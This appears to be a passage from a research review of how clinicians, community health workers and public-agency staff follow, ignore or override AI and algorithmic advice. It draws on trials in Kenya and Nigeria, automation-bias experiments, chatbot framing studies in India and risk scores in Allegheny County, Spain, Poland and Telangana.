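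Penda's managers tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last response on at least one part of the record was red. When an officer fixes the problem behind a red alert, the model checks the record again and usually returns yellow or green. A visit left in red is therefore one in which the officer missed the alert, closed it without reading it or decided not to follow it.

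At the start, clinicians left 35–40% of visits in red whether or not they could see the alerts. Penda's reviewers found that most of the alerts were sound, and from March Penda campaigned to get clinicians to act on them. It appointed respected colleagues at each clinic to coach the others and praised clinicians and clinics that used the tool well. It also told each clinician her left-in-red rate and which tenth of her colleagues she ranked in, which surprised many of those near the bottom. Some clinicians had been writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines, so coaches asked them to type during the visit, when an alert could still affect the patient's care. The rate fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

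The campaign was probably not the only cause of the improvement. Penda had also made the software faster and more reliable during the first month. Red alerts did not always appear on the screen that month, so some officers who seemed to be ignoring them may never have seen them.

To find out whether care improved, 108 physicians graded the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The next table gives the reduction in errors among clinicians who had the tool, compared with those who did not. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

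| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction from March, with coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

In the first month, the results for diagnosis and treatment were compatible with no benefit. From March the benefit was clear, but the intervals for the two periods overlap, so it is less certain that coaching made the difference. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented a treatment error in one of every 14 visits. Combined with the 12.7% reduction, this implies that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and, even after coaching, in about 49% of visits with it.

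Coaching also did not work for some clinicians. Those who were already among the best at resolving alerts went from leaving 20% of visits in red to leaving none. Among those who left the most visits in red, the share rose again towards the end of the campaign. Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had generally disengaged. Their patients got little protection from the tool, which is not apparent from the overall average of 20%.

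The left-in-red rate is a flawed target because it treats every red alert as correct. One officer complained that the tool flagged injections in red even after she had noted that the patient was vomiting and could not keep tablets down. If she rightly kept to her decision, her ranking suffered. Still, the physicians found more errors in visits left in red than in others, so acting on more alerts was probably an improvement overall. The share of visits whose first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, because officers had either learned from the alerts or learned what to write to avoid them.

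There were twelve patient safety reports during the study, seven of them from the group with the tool. In three of those seven, an officer who had seen and followed the alerts would probably have prevented or reduced the harm. One concerned a baby with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, who died. The model had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing, but this was early in the first month and nobody knows whether the officer saw them. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain died after the model produced red alerts that the officer could not see. None of the reports described a new risk created by the model's advice.

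OpenAI had an interest in the result. It funded the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, chose the physicians who graded the notes, and employs several of the authors. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) announced that clinicians who used the tool made fewer errors. The graders were not told who had the tool, which limited the room for bias. But they saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, typically 600 characters by the end of the study against 490. A fuller note can make the same care look better. The graders also differed a good deal. When two of them scored the same visit for treatment, they came within one point of each other on a five-point scale only 67% of the time.

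Patients reported similar recovery whether or not their clinician had the tool. About eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had it said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Only about 40% of patients answered the follow-up call.

### Did patients do better in the randomised trial?

Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to answer this question. The Gates Foundation paid for it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis. From April to July 2025, the researchers enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, 52 of whom had the second version of AI Consult. They phoned the patients after three days and after 14. They counted treatment as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned hospital or emergency care,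 or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw and adjusted results probably differ in direction because some clinics' patients were unevenly split between the two groups. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the control group, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, a raw comparison partly measures the difference between clinics. At 14 of the 16 clinics, the estimate favoured the tool.

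The interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish whether the tool helped patients. The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, and the data were compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that only gives advice. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that it would take about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

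Officers with the tool wrote better notes. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians assessed 2,000 visits, and officers with the tool had 74% higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis and 71% higher odds for the treatment plan. But several more concrete measures hardly changed. Officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients when they had the tool and 79% when they didn't. They were no more likely to discover high blood pressure or malnutrition. However, spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents that the model cost.

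The control group may have made the tool look less effective than it is. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same clinics, so many of the control officers had probably already used some version of AI Consult and may have kept habits they learned from it. Another explanation is that officers acted on too little of the advice. Unlike the earlier study, the trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool.

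### A thousand red alerts

The same panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It judged 918 (91.8%) mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and then looked at what the officer had done.

| The panel's view of the alert | Fully followed | Partly followed | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
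| All alerts | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |

Officers fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow 23.2%. The panel judged whether officers had a good clinical reason for following or not following each alert, and considered 716 of the 1,000 decisions (71.6%) unjustified. This is not the share of patients who were treated wrongly. In 701 of the unjustified decisions (98%), officers had done less than the alert advised, partly following it in 487 and not following it in 214. In the other 15, they had followed it fully when the panel thought they should not have. These results don't cover ordinary visits, because the panel looked only at cases in which the model had found a problem it classed as critical.

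The panel may have been too strict. It accepted only 86 of the 573 decisions to follow only part of an alert. An officer who changes a prescription but skips a suggested test may know that the clinic has run out of test kits or that the patient cannot pay, and notes often leave out these details. Safe advice is also not always useful. Njeri told NPR that the recommendations were helpful about half the time and that the others were seldom wrong. An officer who sees five or six patients an hour has some reason to skip a suggestion that is harmless but adds little. Ignoring 206 sound alerts about problems that the model had marked as critical is harder to defend.

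### Officers more often followed too little than too much

Officers at Penda ignored good advice much more often than they followed bad advice. In the 2024 records, they ignored helpful advice about a risk in 362 visits and adopted harmful advice in 67, a ratio of more than five to one. Among the red alerts in the trial, they ignored 206 safe ones and followed 25 unsafe ones at least in part, a ratio of about eight to one. The second ratio would be much higher if it also counted the safe alerts that they followed only in part.

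This was because bad advice was rare, and it does not mean that officers were good at resisting it. They at least partly followed 60% of the unsafe red alerts, close to the 58% of harmful replies that reached the final record in 2024. A less accurate model could therefore have caused many more mistakes. The counts also give all advice equal weight, although one dangerous dose can do more harm than dozens of ignored reminders.

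Staff can also over-rely on the model by missing a problem because no alert appeared. The panel in the trial reviewed red alerts, so it could not see what officers overlooked when the model raised no concern. In the 2025 study, three of the safety reports concerned problems for which the tool had suggested no safer alternative, including a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. Nobody knows whether those officers would have been more careful without the tool. Clinicians with the tool made fewer errors overall, so the alerts must have prevented more errors than any such complacency caused, at least as far as the graders could tell from the notes.

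## Can workers tell good advice from bad?

Penda's red alerts give a rough estimate of how well officers tell right advice from wrong. Officers at least partly followed 78% of the alerts that the panel considered safe and 60% of those it considered unsafe. But there were only 42 unsafe alerts, so the 60% is very uncertain, and the gap disappears if only full compliance counts (20% against 21%). A study in northern Nigeria was a better test because it included more bad advice and had a judge who had seen the patient.

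### Two plans for every patient

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) worked with two private clinics in the city of Kano. The 21 participants were community health extension workers, who hold a three-year diploma that covers outreach, prevention and basic care. They are often the main providers in understaffed public clinics.

Between January and May 2025, the workers saw 660 patients. For each one, the worker took a history, examined the patient and wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. She could make a prescription depend on a test result, for example a malaria drug only if the malaria test was positive. The software sent her note to a language model, which returned feedback, and she then wrote a revised plan. The researchers had trained the workers to treat the feedback as possibly flawed and to adopt only what they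 agreed with.

A physician at the clinic examined the patient from scratch and decided on the treatment, so neither of the worker's plans affected the patient's care. Later that day or the next, the physician graded both plans without being told which was the revised one. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, even if nobody had ordered them.

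One woman in the study had a painful leg joint and a blood pressure of 163/107. The model advised the worker to measure the pressure again, check the joint for swelling, redness or stiffness, and reconsider naproxen, a painkiller that can raise blood pressure. The worker could do the two checks on the spot. Deciding about the naproxen was harder, because the worker had to weigh the woman's pain against a risk she could not measure.

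### Many changes, little improvement

After reading the feedback, workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, the diagnosis for 41% and the tests for 33%. They reported that the model helped them provide better care in 95% of encounters.

The physicians saw little improvement. They found the treatment less than fully appropriate in 64% of the first plans, and the revised plans were about one percentage point better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The next table shows the specific problems they found. It covers only about 450 patients because a software fault spoiled the random ordering of the plans until late February.

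| Problem the physician found | First plan | Change after feedback (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing diagnosis | 42.6% | 0.0 |
| Wrong or unnecessary diagnosis | 18.6% | +0.2 |
| Missing medicine | 38.3% | −2.5 |
| Wrong or unnecessary medicine | 20.8% | +0.4 |
| Missing care instructions | 41.1% | −2.2 |
| Wrong or unnecessary care instructions | 4.5% | −0.2 |

Only the reductions in missing medicines and missing instructions were statistically significant, but the number of tests that the physicians thought unlikely to be useful rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients. Prejudice against AI probably does not explain these grades. The physicians correctly guessed which plan the model had influenced 58% of the time, and they tended to give higher grades to the plan they guessed.

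The laboratory results do not depend on anyone's opinion of the plans. The table shows how many patients with and without each condition would have been tested under each plan. Patients without symptoms count as not having the condition.

| Patients | Number | Test in first plan | Test in revised plan | Test in physician's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With malaria | 15 | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Without malaria | 560 | 300 | 278 | 129 |
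| With urinary tract infection | 15 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Without urinary tract infection | 339 | 25 | 38 | 11 |
| With anaemia | 49 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Without anaemia | 400 | 37 | 60 | 16 |

The feedback spared 22 people a needless malaria test, but it led to 36 more needless tests for anaemia and urinary tract infection, and to one more detected case of each. Only one of the 24 extra anaemia tests with a known result was positive, although 11% of the adults in the sample had anaemia. Testing adults at random would probably have found at least as many cases. The extra tests for urinary tract infection may still be worthwhile, since they cost about 50 cents each.

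In the one malaria case that dropped out, the worker received good advice from the model, which was to make sure the malaria test was positive before starting treatment. She then removed the test from the plan and kept the drug.

### Doctors who saw only the notes

Three academic physicians in Kano took a more favourable view. They read the notes on 59 patients for whom the clinic physician had judged the first plan very harmful or had rated the two plans very differently, and two of them graded each case. They found that the share of plans with errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision. The clinic physicians, grading the same patients, found a drop of 4 points, which could have been due to chance. The two groups were closer on the risk of long-term harm, which fell by 8 points in the academics' grading and 7 in the clinic physicians', though only the academics' figure was statistically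 significant.

Abaluck and colleagues traced the disagreement mainly to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model often led workers to do more for these patients, and the academics gave more credit for this than the clinic physicians did. The academics may have understood the long-term risks better. The clinic physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that more aggressive treatment would work for them. The study's results cannot show which group was right.

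The disagreement is another reason to be cautious about the Penda results, where the graders also saw only the notes. Someone who reads only the notes can judge whether a plan fits what the worker wrote down, but not whether she missed something.

### Which recommendations the workers followed

The lack of improvement could mean that the advice was poor or that workers chose badly from it. To find out, Abaluck and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5, split the feedback into separate recommendations. GPT-5 labelled each one by whether it would move the worker's plan closer to the physician's or further away, then compared the two plans to see whether the worker had followed it.

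The feedback contained 3.8 recommended changes per patient. About 53% led towards the physician's plan, 35% led away from it, and the direction of the rest was unclear. Workers followed 34% of the recommended changes. Abaluck and colleagues point out that 58% of the changes workers followed led towards the physician's plan, only slightly more than the 53% expected from choosing at random.

Dividing the recommendations followed by the recommendations made gives a follow rate for each kind. The numbers in brackets are per 100 patients, rounded.

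| Subject of the recommendation | Followed if it led towards the physician's plan | Followed if it led away | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% (25 of 49) | 35% (15 of 43) | 17 points |
| Laboratory tests | 48% (18 of 37) | 45% (22 of 49) | 3 points |
| Advice for the patient | 34% (12 of 36) | 11% (2 of 16) | 22 points |
| History and examination | 24% (18 of 73) | 23% (5 of 22) | 1 point |
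| All | 37% (74 of 198) | 34% (44 of 132) | 4 points |

Workers were much better at telling good advice from bad on prescriptions and on advice for the patient than the overall gap of 4 points suggests. The overall gap understates this because good and bad recommendations tended to concern different subjects. History and examination accounted for 37% of the good recommendations but only 17% of the bad ones, and workers seldom followed these whether they were good or bad. Laboratory tests accounted for 19% of the good recommendations and 37% of the bad ones, and workers followed nearly half of these either way. If good and bad recommendations had the same mix of subjects, the overall gap would be between 9 and 10 points.

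Workers may have judged prescriptions better because they know the common drugs and their uses. They may see little reason to refuse an extra test because it seems harmless. The low rates for history and examination are partly due to the way they were measured. If a worker took a patient's blood pressure again and got the same reading, her note might not change, and GPT-5 would count the recommendation as ignored.

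### Would they have done better to follow everything?

If we treat the physician's plan as the right answer, a version of the net-benefit formula is the steps towards that plan minus the steps away from it. The next table compares what the workers did with what would have happened if they had followed every recommendation.

| Subject of the recommendation | Net steps towards the physician's plan per 100 patients: actual | If workers had followed everything |
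|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | +10 | +6 |
| Laboratory tests | −4 | −12 |
| Advice for the patient | +10 | +21 |
| History and examination | +13 | +51 |
| All | +30 | +66 |

If the workers had followed all of the model's advice, their plans would have moved more than twice as far towards the physicians' plans as they did. Most of that gain would have come from advice on history-taking and examination, which affects what the worker knows about the patient but may not change the treatment. The workers did better on prescriptions by choosing which advice to follow than they would have by following all of it, but they would have done best to ignore the model's advice on tests.

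A worker would have gained about 82 steps per 100 patients by following all the recommendations on history, examination and advice, using her own judgement on prescriptions, and ignoring the suggested tests. But no worker could have discovered this rule from the 25 to 40 patients she saw, because she never learned which recommendations the physician would have agreed with.

These calculations have several weaknesses. They give every recommendation the same weight and treat the physician as always right, although the physicians ordered a blood test for only 4 of the 49 patients with anaemia. If the model suggested testing one of the other 45, GPT-5 would have labelled the suggestion a step away from the physician's plan.

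GPT-5's labels are another source of doubt, especially for prescriptions. Abaluck and colleagues also compared the lists of drugs directly, after two of them had grouped equivalent products. The revised plans contained 5 more drugs per 100 patients that the physician had not prescribed, and left out only 1 fewer that the physician had. The drug counts suggest that prescriptions moved slightly away from the physicians', whereas the labels suggest a net gain. The labels may reflect improvements that a drug count misses, such as a corrected dose. Until someone explains the difference, the 17-point gap for prescriptions is only tentative evidence that workers can pick out good advice.

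The setting may also have affected how carefully workers chose. Their plans had no consequences for the patients, and they said they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician. They might judge advice better on the simpler cases they usually treat themselves.

Some of the bad advice came from gaps in the workers' notes. Abaluck and colleagues tested this by replacing the worker's record of symptoms and examination findings with the physician's and asking the model for new feedback. Good recommendations on tests rose from 37 to 47 per 100 patients, and bad ones fell from 49 to 42. Recommendations on prescriptions hardly changed, and the model still made about 125 recommendations per 100 patients that led away from the physician's plan. Better questioning of patients would therefore remove only a small part of the bad advice.

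### Errors that workers noticed but did not report

After each patient, the researchers asked the worker whether the model had made an error. Workers said yes in 3 of 642 encounters (0.5%). When they left the study, 10 of the 18 who answered the question (56%) agreed that the model's feedback had contained errors. The three reports came from at most three workers, so at least seven of the ten had apparently noticed an error without reporting it.

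Abaluck and colleagues suggest that workers reported few errors because they had to write an explanation for each one. A clinic that relied on these reports would have concluded that the model was almost never wrong. Few workers lost trust in the model after noticing errors, since 17 of 19 said on leaving that they trusted its advice.

### Specialists make the same mistakes

Even experts who are able to check AI advice can follow it when it is wrong. In *Automation bias in mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to score 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to win the radiologists' confidence, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez reports that inexperienced radiologists scored about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was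 wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. All of them could have checked the suggestions against the images. Wrong suggestions were far more common than in real systems, so the experiment shows that experts can be misled but does not measure how often this happens in practice.

Sánchez also describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers detected) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

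Training workers to evaluate AI critically may help them recognise bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of physicians who already had such training. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

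Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the average loss on those cases was about 28 points. The loss may have been larger among physicians who read the recommendations, because NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

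Training did not remove the problem in this trial, but it may still have helped. As Sánchez notes, there was no untrained group for comparison. There was also no group without ChatGPT, so some of the 14 points may reflect the loss of correct advice rather than harm from wrong advice.

### What Indian health workers expect of AI

Community health workers have less medical knowledge than these doctors, but many expect to notice when an AI is wrong. For *It cannot do all of my work*, Okolo, Kamath and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 health workers in Uttar Pradesh by telephone. Each had watched a short video in which a health worker scans a sick baby with a phone and an AI app diagnoses pneumonia. The video mentioned that the app sometimes makes mistakes.

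Seventeen of the women said they would trust the app. One reasoned that "the app is a machine, hence it is trustworthy". Six said they would believe the app over their own diagnosis if the two conflicted. Yet 15 thought they could use their knowledge and experience to recognize when it was wrong, and only one considered that she might miss an error. None of them had used such an app, so the interviews show only what they expected to do. Okolo and colleagues suspect that in practice many would simply accept the result.

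Twelve of the women said they would check a doubtful result by running the app two or three times. This makes sense if the photograph was blurred. But some planned to repeat the test until the result matched their own diagnosis, which would make it worthless. Suppose an app for a yes-or-no diagnosis is right on 80% of scans and its errors vary randomly from scan to scan. A worker whose own diagnosis is wrong then has a 67% chance of getting at least one matching result in five scans.

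A worker who misunderstands an AI tool's explanation of its advice can become more confident without getting better at judging that advice. In *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value* (Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), Indian health workers tried a prototype that predicted jaundice in newborns and gave reasons for its predictions. They thought explanations would help them learn new skills and make patients trust the tool more. But they widely misread even simple visual explanations, according to Sehgal and colleagues' summary of the study.

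Workers may also use a tool for things it was not built to do. Sehgal and colleagues showed 20 ASHAs a chatbot built to play a client in practice conversations about family planning. Several suggested playing its audio to clients' families or asking it for clinical information.

### The voice in which advice arrives

The strongest evidence on whether ASHAs can tell good advice from bad comes from the experiment in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain showed 61 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan pictures of chatbot conversations and asked whether they would follow the advice. About half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Some questions had a clear answer in the ASHAs' training, such as when to give a baby the tuberculosis vaccine. Others had an official answer that is hard to carry out, such as what to do when a woman wants to give birth in a clinic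 but her family objects.

On the clear questions, the ASHAs followed 85% of the right answers and 59% of the wrong ones, a gap of 26 points. On the harder ones, they followed 85% and 62%. The researchers presented the advice in four voices, and the results varied very widely between them. One chatbot gave plain information, another described what most ASHAs in the area do, a third told a story about a fellow ASHA, and the last cited Health Department guidelines. The table combines the clear and the harder questions.

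| Voice of the chatbot | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain information | 84% (21 of 25) | 55% (18 of 33) | 29 points |
| What most local ASHAs do | 79% (23 of 29) | 69% (20 of 29) | 10 points |
| A fellow ASHA's story | 86% (24 of 28) | 94% (34 of 36) | −9 points |
| Health Department | 90% (35 of 39) | 8% (2 of 25) | 82 points |

The ASHAs followed almost all the advice presented as a colleague's story, whether it was right or wrong. When advice was presented in the Health Department's name, they rejected nearly all the wrong answers and still followed nine in ten of the right ones. The numbers are small, but the difference between 34 of 36 and 2 of 25 is far too large to be due to chance.

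The ASHAs tended to prefer the chatbots that left them worse at telling good advice from bad. When they compared the chatbots in pairs, 53 of the 61 chose the one with colleagues' stories over its rival, while the Health Department's won only 11 of its 61 comparisons. Many found the official voice cold, and one said it seemed to be checking her instead of helping her. The most popular version had the worst discrimination, so a developer who relied on the workers' preferences would have chosen the wrong one for this purpose.

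Wadhwa and colleagues think that the official tone made the ASHAs pause and compare the answer with what they had learned, and one ASHA described doing this. The content of the messages may also have mattered. An ASHA who knows the guidelines can recognize a false statement about them. But if a chatbot tells her that a colleague stopped trying to persuade a reluctant family, she has no reason to doubt it, because the colleague may well have done so. She may then take the story as a recommendation.

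Either explanation depends on the ASHAs already knowing the answer. The questions came from their training or from familiar problems at work, and the ASHAs had been in the job for 15 years on average. If an ASHA asks a real chatbot about something she has never learned, she has nothing to compare its answer with. In that case, the Health Department's name might make her more likely to accept a mistake. The official voice could also lose its effect as ASHAs get used to it.

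The benefit of such caution also depends on how often the tool is wrong. In ASHABot's pilot, about 3% of the answers it gave were inaccurate. At that error rate, an ASHA who followed advice at the average rates for clear questions would reject 15 right answers and one wrong one in every 100. If the advice came in the Health Department's voice, she would reject 10 right answers and nearly three wrong ones. Even then, her caution would reduce harm overall only if following a wrong answer were more than about 3.6 times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

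Wadhwa and colleagues consider following wrong advice the more serious error, because an ASHA who rejects a correct answer can still rely on her training, her supervisor and her peers. That is reasonable when she knows the subject or can reach someone who does. If she asked the chatbot because nobody else could help, rejecting a correct answer may keep a sick child from getting to hospital.

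## When do workers override or ignore a tool, and are they right to?

When an ASHA ignores a chatbot's advice, usually nobody records it. Public agencies often keep better records because their staff log each decision about a family or claimant alongside the software's recommendation. Researchers have studied these records most closely at the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has used a risk score since August 2016.

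A call screener at Allegheny County's hotline takes down a report of suspected neglect, looks up the family's records and runs the tool, which returns a score from 1 to 20. She recommends whether to send an investigator, and her supervisor decides. In the tool's first version, a score of 18 or more for the risk of foster care made investigation the default. A supervisor who wanted to close the report had to override the default and document her reasons. The department that runs the hotline has since added a default that closes a report if the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven (Allegheny County DHS, 2024).

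Supervisors have often used this power. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that staff closed 34% of the reports that the software had flagged for mandatory investigation. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) put the figure at 21%, partly because it counted children instead of reports and used scores that the county had later corrected.

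### A fault that produced wrong scores

The county needed corrected scores because, until the end of 2017, a software fault made some database queries wrongly return zero. The tool therefore calculated some scores as if parts of a family's history did not exist. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compared the scores staff saw with those they should have seen, in 11,802 reports where staff had a free choice. Most of the scores staff saw were right or nearly right.

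Staff made up for many of the scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. There, they investigated 57% of the reports that the software wrongly flagged for mandatory investigation, compared with 66% of all flagged reports.

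The investigators' findings suggest that staff were right about the low scores. In the same 11-to-15 band, the county opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families. Investigators never see the score, so it could not have influenced their findings.

Unlike most frontline workers, the screeners could open the family's records, which were correct even when the tool misread them, and many had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. The tool gave no reasons for its score. An explanation might have exposed the fault, but it might also have persuaded staff they didn't need to open the records.

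However, staff may not have noticed anything wrong with the scores, because a screener who read the records and paid little attention to the score would have produced much the same pattern. The tool does seem to have had some effect, since the investigation rate for reports that deserved the mandatory flag rose from 58% to 71% after it was introduced. But staff investigated these reports about as often when the fault had hidden the flag, which suggests that the flag did not cause the rise. Large errors in the score were uncommon, so the data cannot show how much attention staff paid to it.

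### What the screeners knew that the score did not

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They listened in on 32 calls and watched the supervisors make 14 decisions with the tool.

The staff overrode the score mostly because of details in the allegation or the family's situation. Some families had high scores because separated parents kept reporting each other during a custody dispute. In another case, the score seemed high because of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Such details also led staff to investigate low-scoring families, including one in which the caller was worried about a visiting relative whom the score did not take into account. Since 2018 the tool has used the allegation, but only as a broad category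 such as "neglect" or "parent/child conflict".

Staff also overrode scores because of beliefs about the tool that were only partly right. The county had told them little about how it worked. Many thought that adding people to a report always raised the score. Adding parents or alleged perpetrators does raise it, but adding children lowers it. A screener who discounts a large family's score because of the number of children is therefore correcting for an error the tool does not make.

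Staff also disagreed with the tool because they were answering a different question. The tool predicts what will happen to a child over two years, while many screeners cared most about whether the child was safe now. Cheng and colleagues watched a caseworker handle a report that scored 20, the maximum. The child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no use in investigating the family and wanted to close the report. The investigation could have been pointless even if the forecast was accurate.

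Grimon and Mills provide the best evidence that such judgements can help children. The teams in their trial looked at the score in at least 73% of decisions. Child injuries fell even though the teams investigated no more families overall and no more high-scoring families. Grimon and Mills estimate that requiring teams to investigate high-scoring families would probably have produced worse results than letting them choose. They could not test this directly because the law did not allow the algorithm to decide alone for any group of families. They suggest that the teams considered whether a visit would help the child, which the score did not predict.

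### Did the overrides make decisions fairer?

Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions Allegheny staff made with those the tool would have made alone. The county then sent corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. The table uses the corrected figures.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
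|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone, investigating scores of 15 and above | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Tool alone, investigating only mandatory flags | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

The comparison with a cut-off of 15 somewhat exaggerates the effect of the overrides, because staff investigated about 47% of these children and would have investigated about 59% if they had followed the tool at that cut-off. But the racial gap would still be wider than it was under the staff's decisions if they followed the tool only in the mandatory cases and investigated no others, which would mean far fewer investigations. Some caseworkers consciously allowed for biased reporting. Others said they never looked at race, but they discounted scores that seemed to reflect a family's long contact with public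 services, and Black families tend to have more such contact.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that the comparison with the tool alone is purely theoretical, since the county never meant it to decide by itself. They compared decisions before and after the tool's introduction, using data from 2010 to 2020, and found that it narrowed the gap in investigation rates between Black and white families by 3.3 percentage points, from about 11. Vaithianathan led the team that developed the tool, so she has a stake in the answer. The two results are compatible, because staff with the tool can treat Black and white families more alike than either the tool alone or staff without it.

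A smaller gap does not prove that staff chose the right families. Cheng and colleagues first found that the tool alone would have been more accurate than staff using it (51.0% against 46.5%). With the corrected data, the staff were more accurate (50.4% against 48.4%), and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was better. Their measure counts an investigation as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the family again within two months, and the investigation can affect both outcomes.

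Overrides can also make decisions less fair. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites a study of bail hearings in Kentucky in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The racial gap in detention grew after the courts introduced the scores.

### Staff who almost never override

In some public services, staff accept nearly all of a tool's recommendations. Spanish police use software called VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and it assigns a risk level that determines how much protection the woman gets. Officers can raise the level, but the Eticas Foundation's *External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases.

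From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles based on a short computer-guided interview. The profile determined what help they could get. Staff could change the profile, but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The reasons included lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland abandoned the system in 2019 after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it.

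Officials in the Indian state of Telangana let through errors made by Samagra Vedika, software that combines government databases to judge whether households qualify for benefits such as subsidised food. Al Jazeera's *How an algorithm denied food to thousands of poor in India's Telangana* (2024) describes a rickshaw puller whose family lost its food ration because the software had confused him with a car owner of a similar name. A visit to his home would have exposed the mistake. When the Supreme Court made officials recheck cancelled ration cards, about 7.5% of the applications they had processed by July 2022 came from families who were eligible after all.

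Fear of blame gives staff a reason to follow a tool they think is wrong. A job centre clerk who changes a profile and turns out to be wrong has made a personal mistake, whereas accepting a bad profile is following procedure. Allegheny's staff often overrode their tool but still felt this pressure. An analytics team discussed the staff's override rates at monthly meetings, and some staff believed there was an unspoken limit on overrides. One told Kawakami and colleagues that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Some admitted sending investigators to families against their own judgement.

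Having to justify overrides in writing also deterred staff from making them. The tool's designers wanted this requirement to make staff stop and think, and to collect feedback on wrong scores. But staff found it tedious and seldom heard back, or got a reply explaining why the score was right after all. A few minutes of typing is reasonable when an override is justified, but only staff who disagree with the tool have to do it, so those who follow a bad recommendation write nothing.

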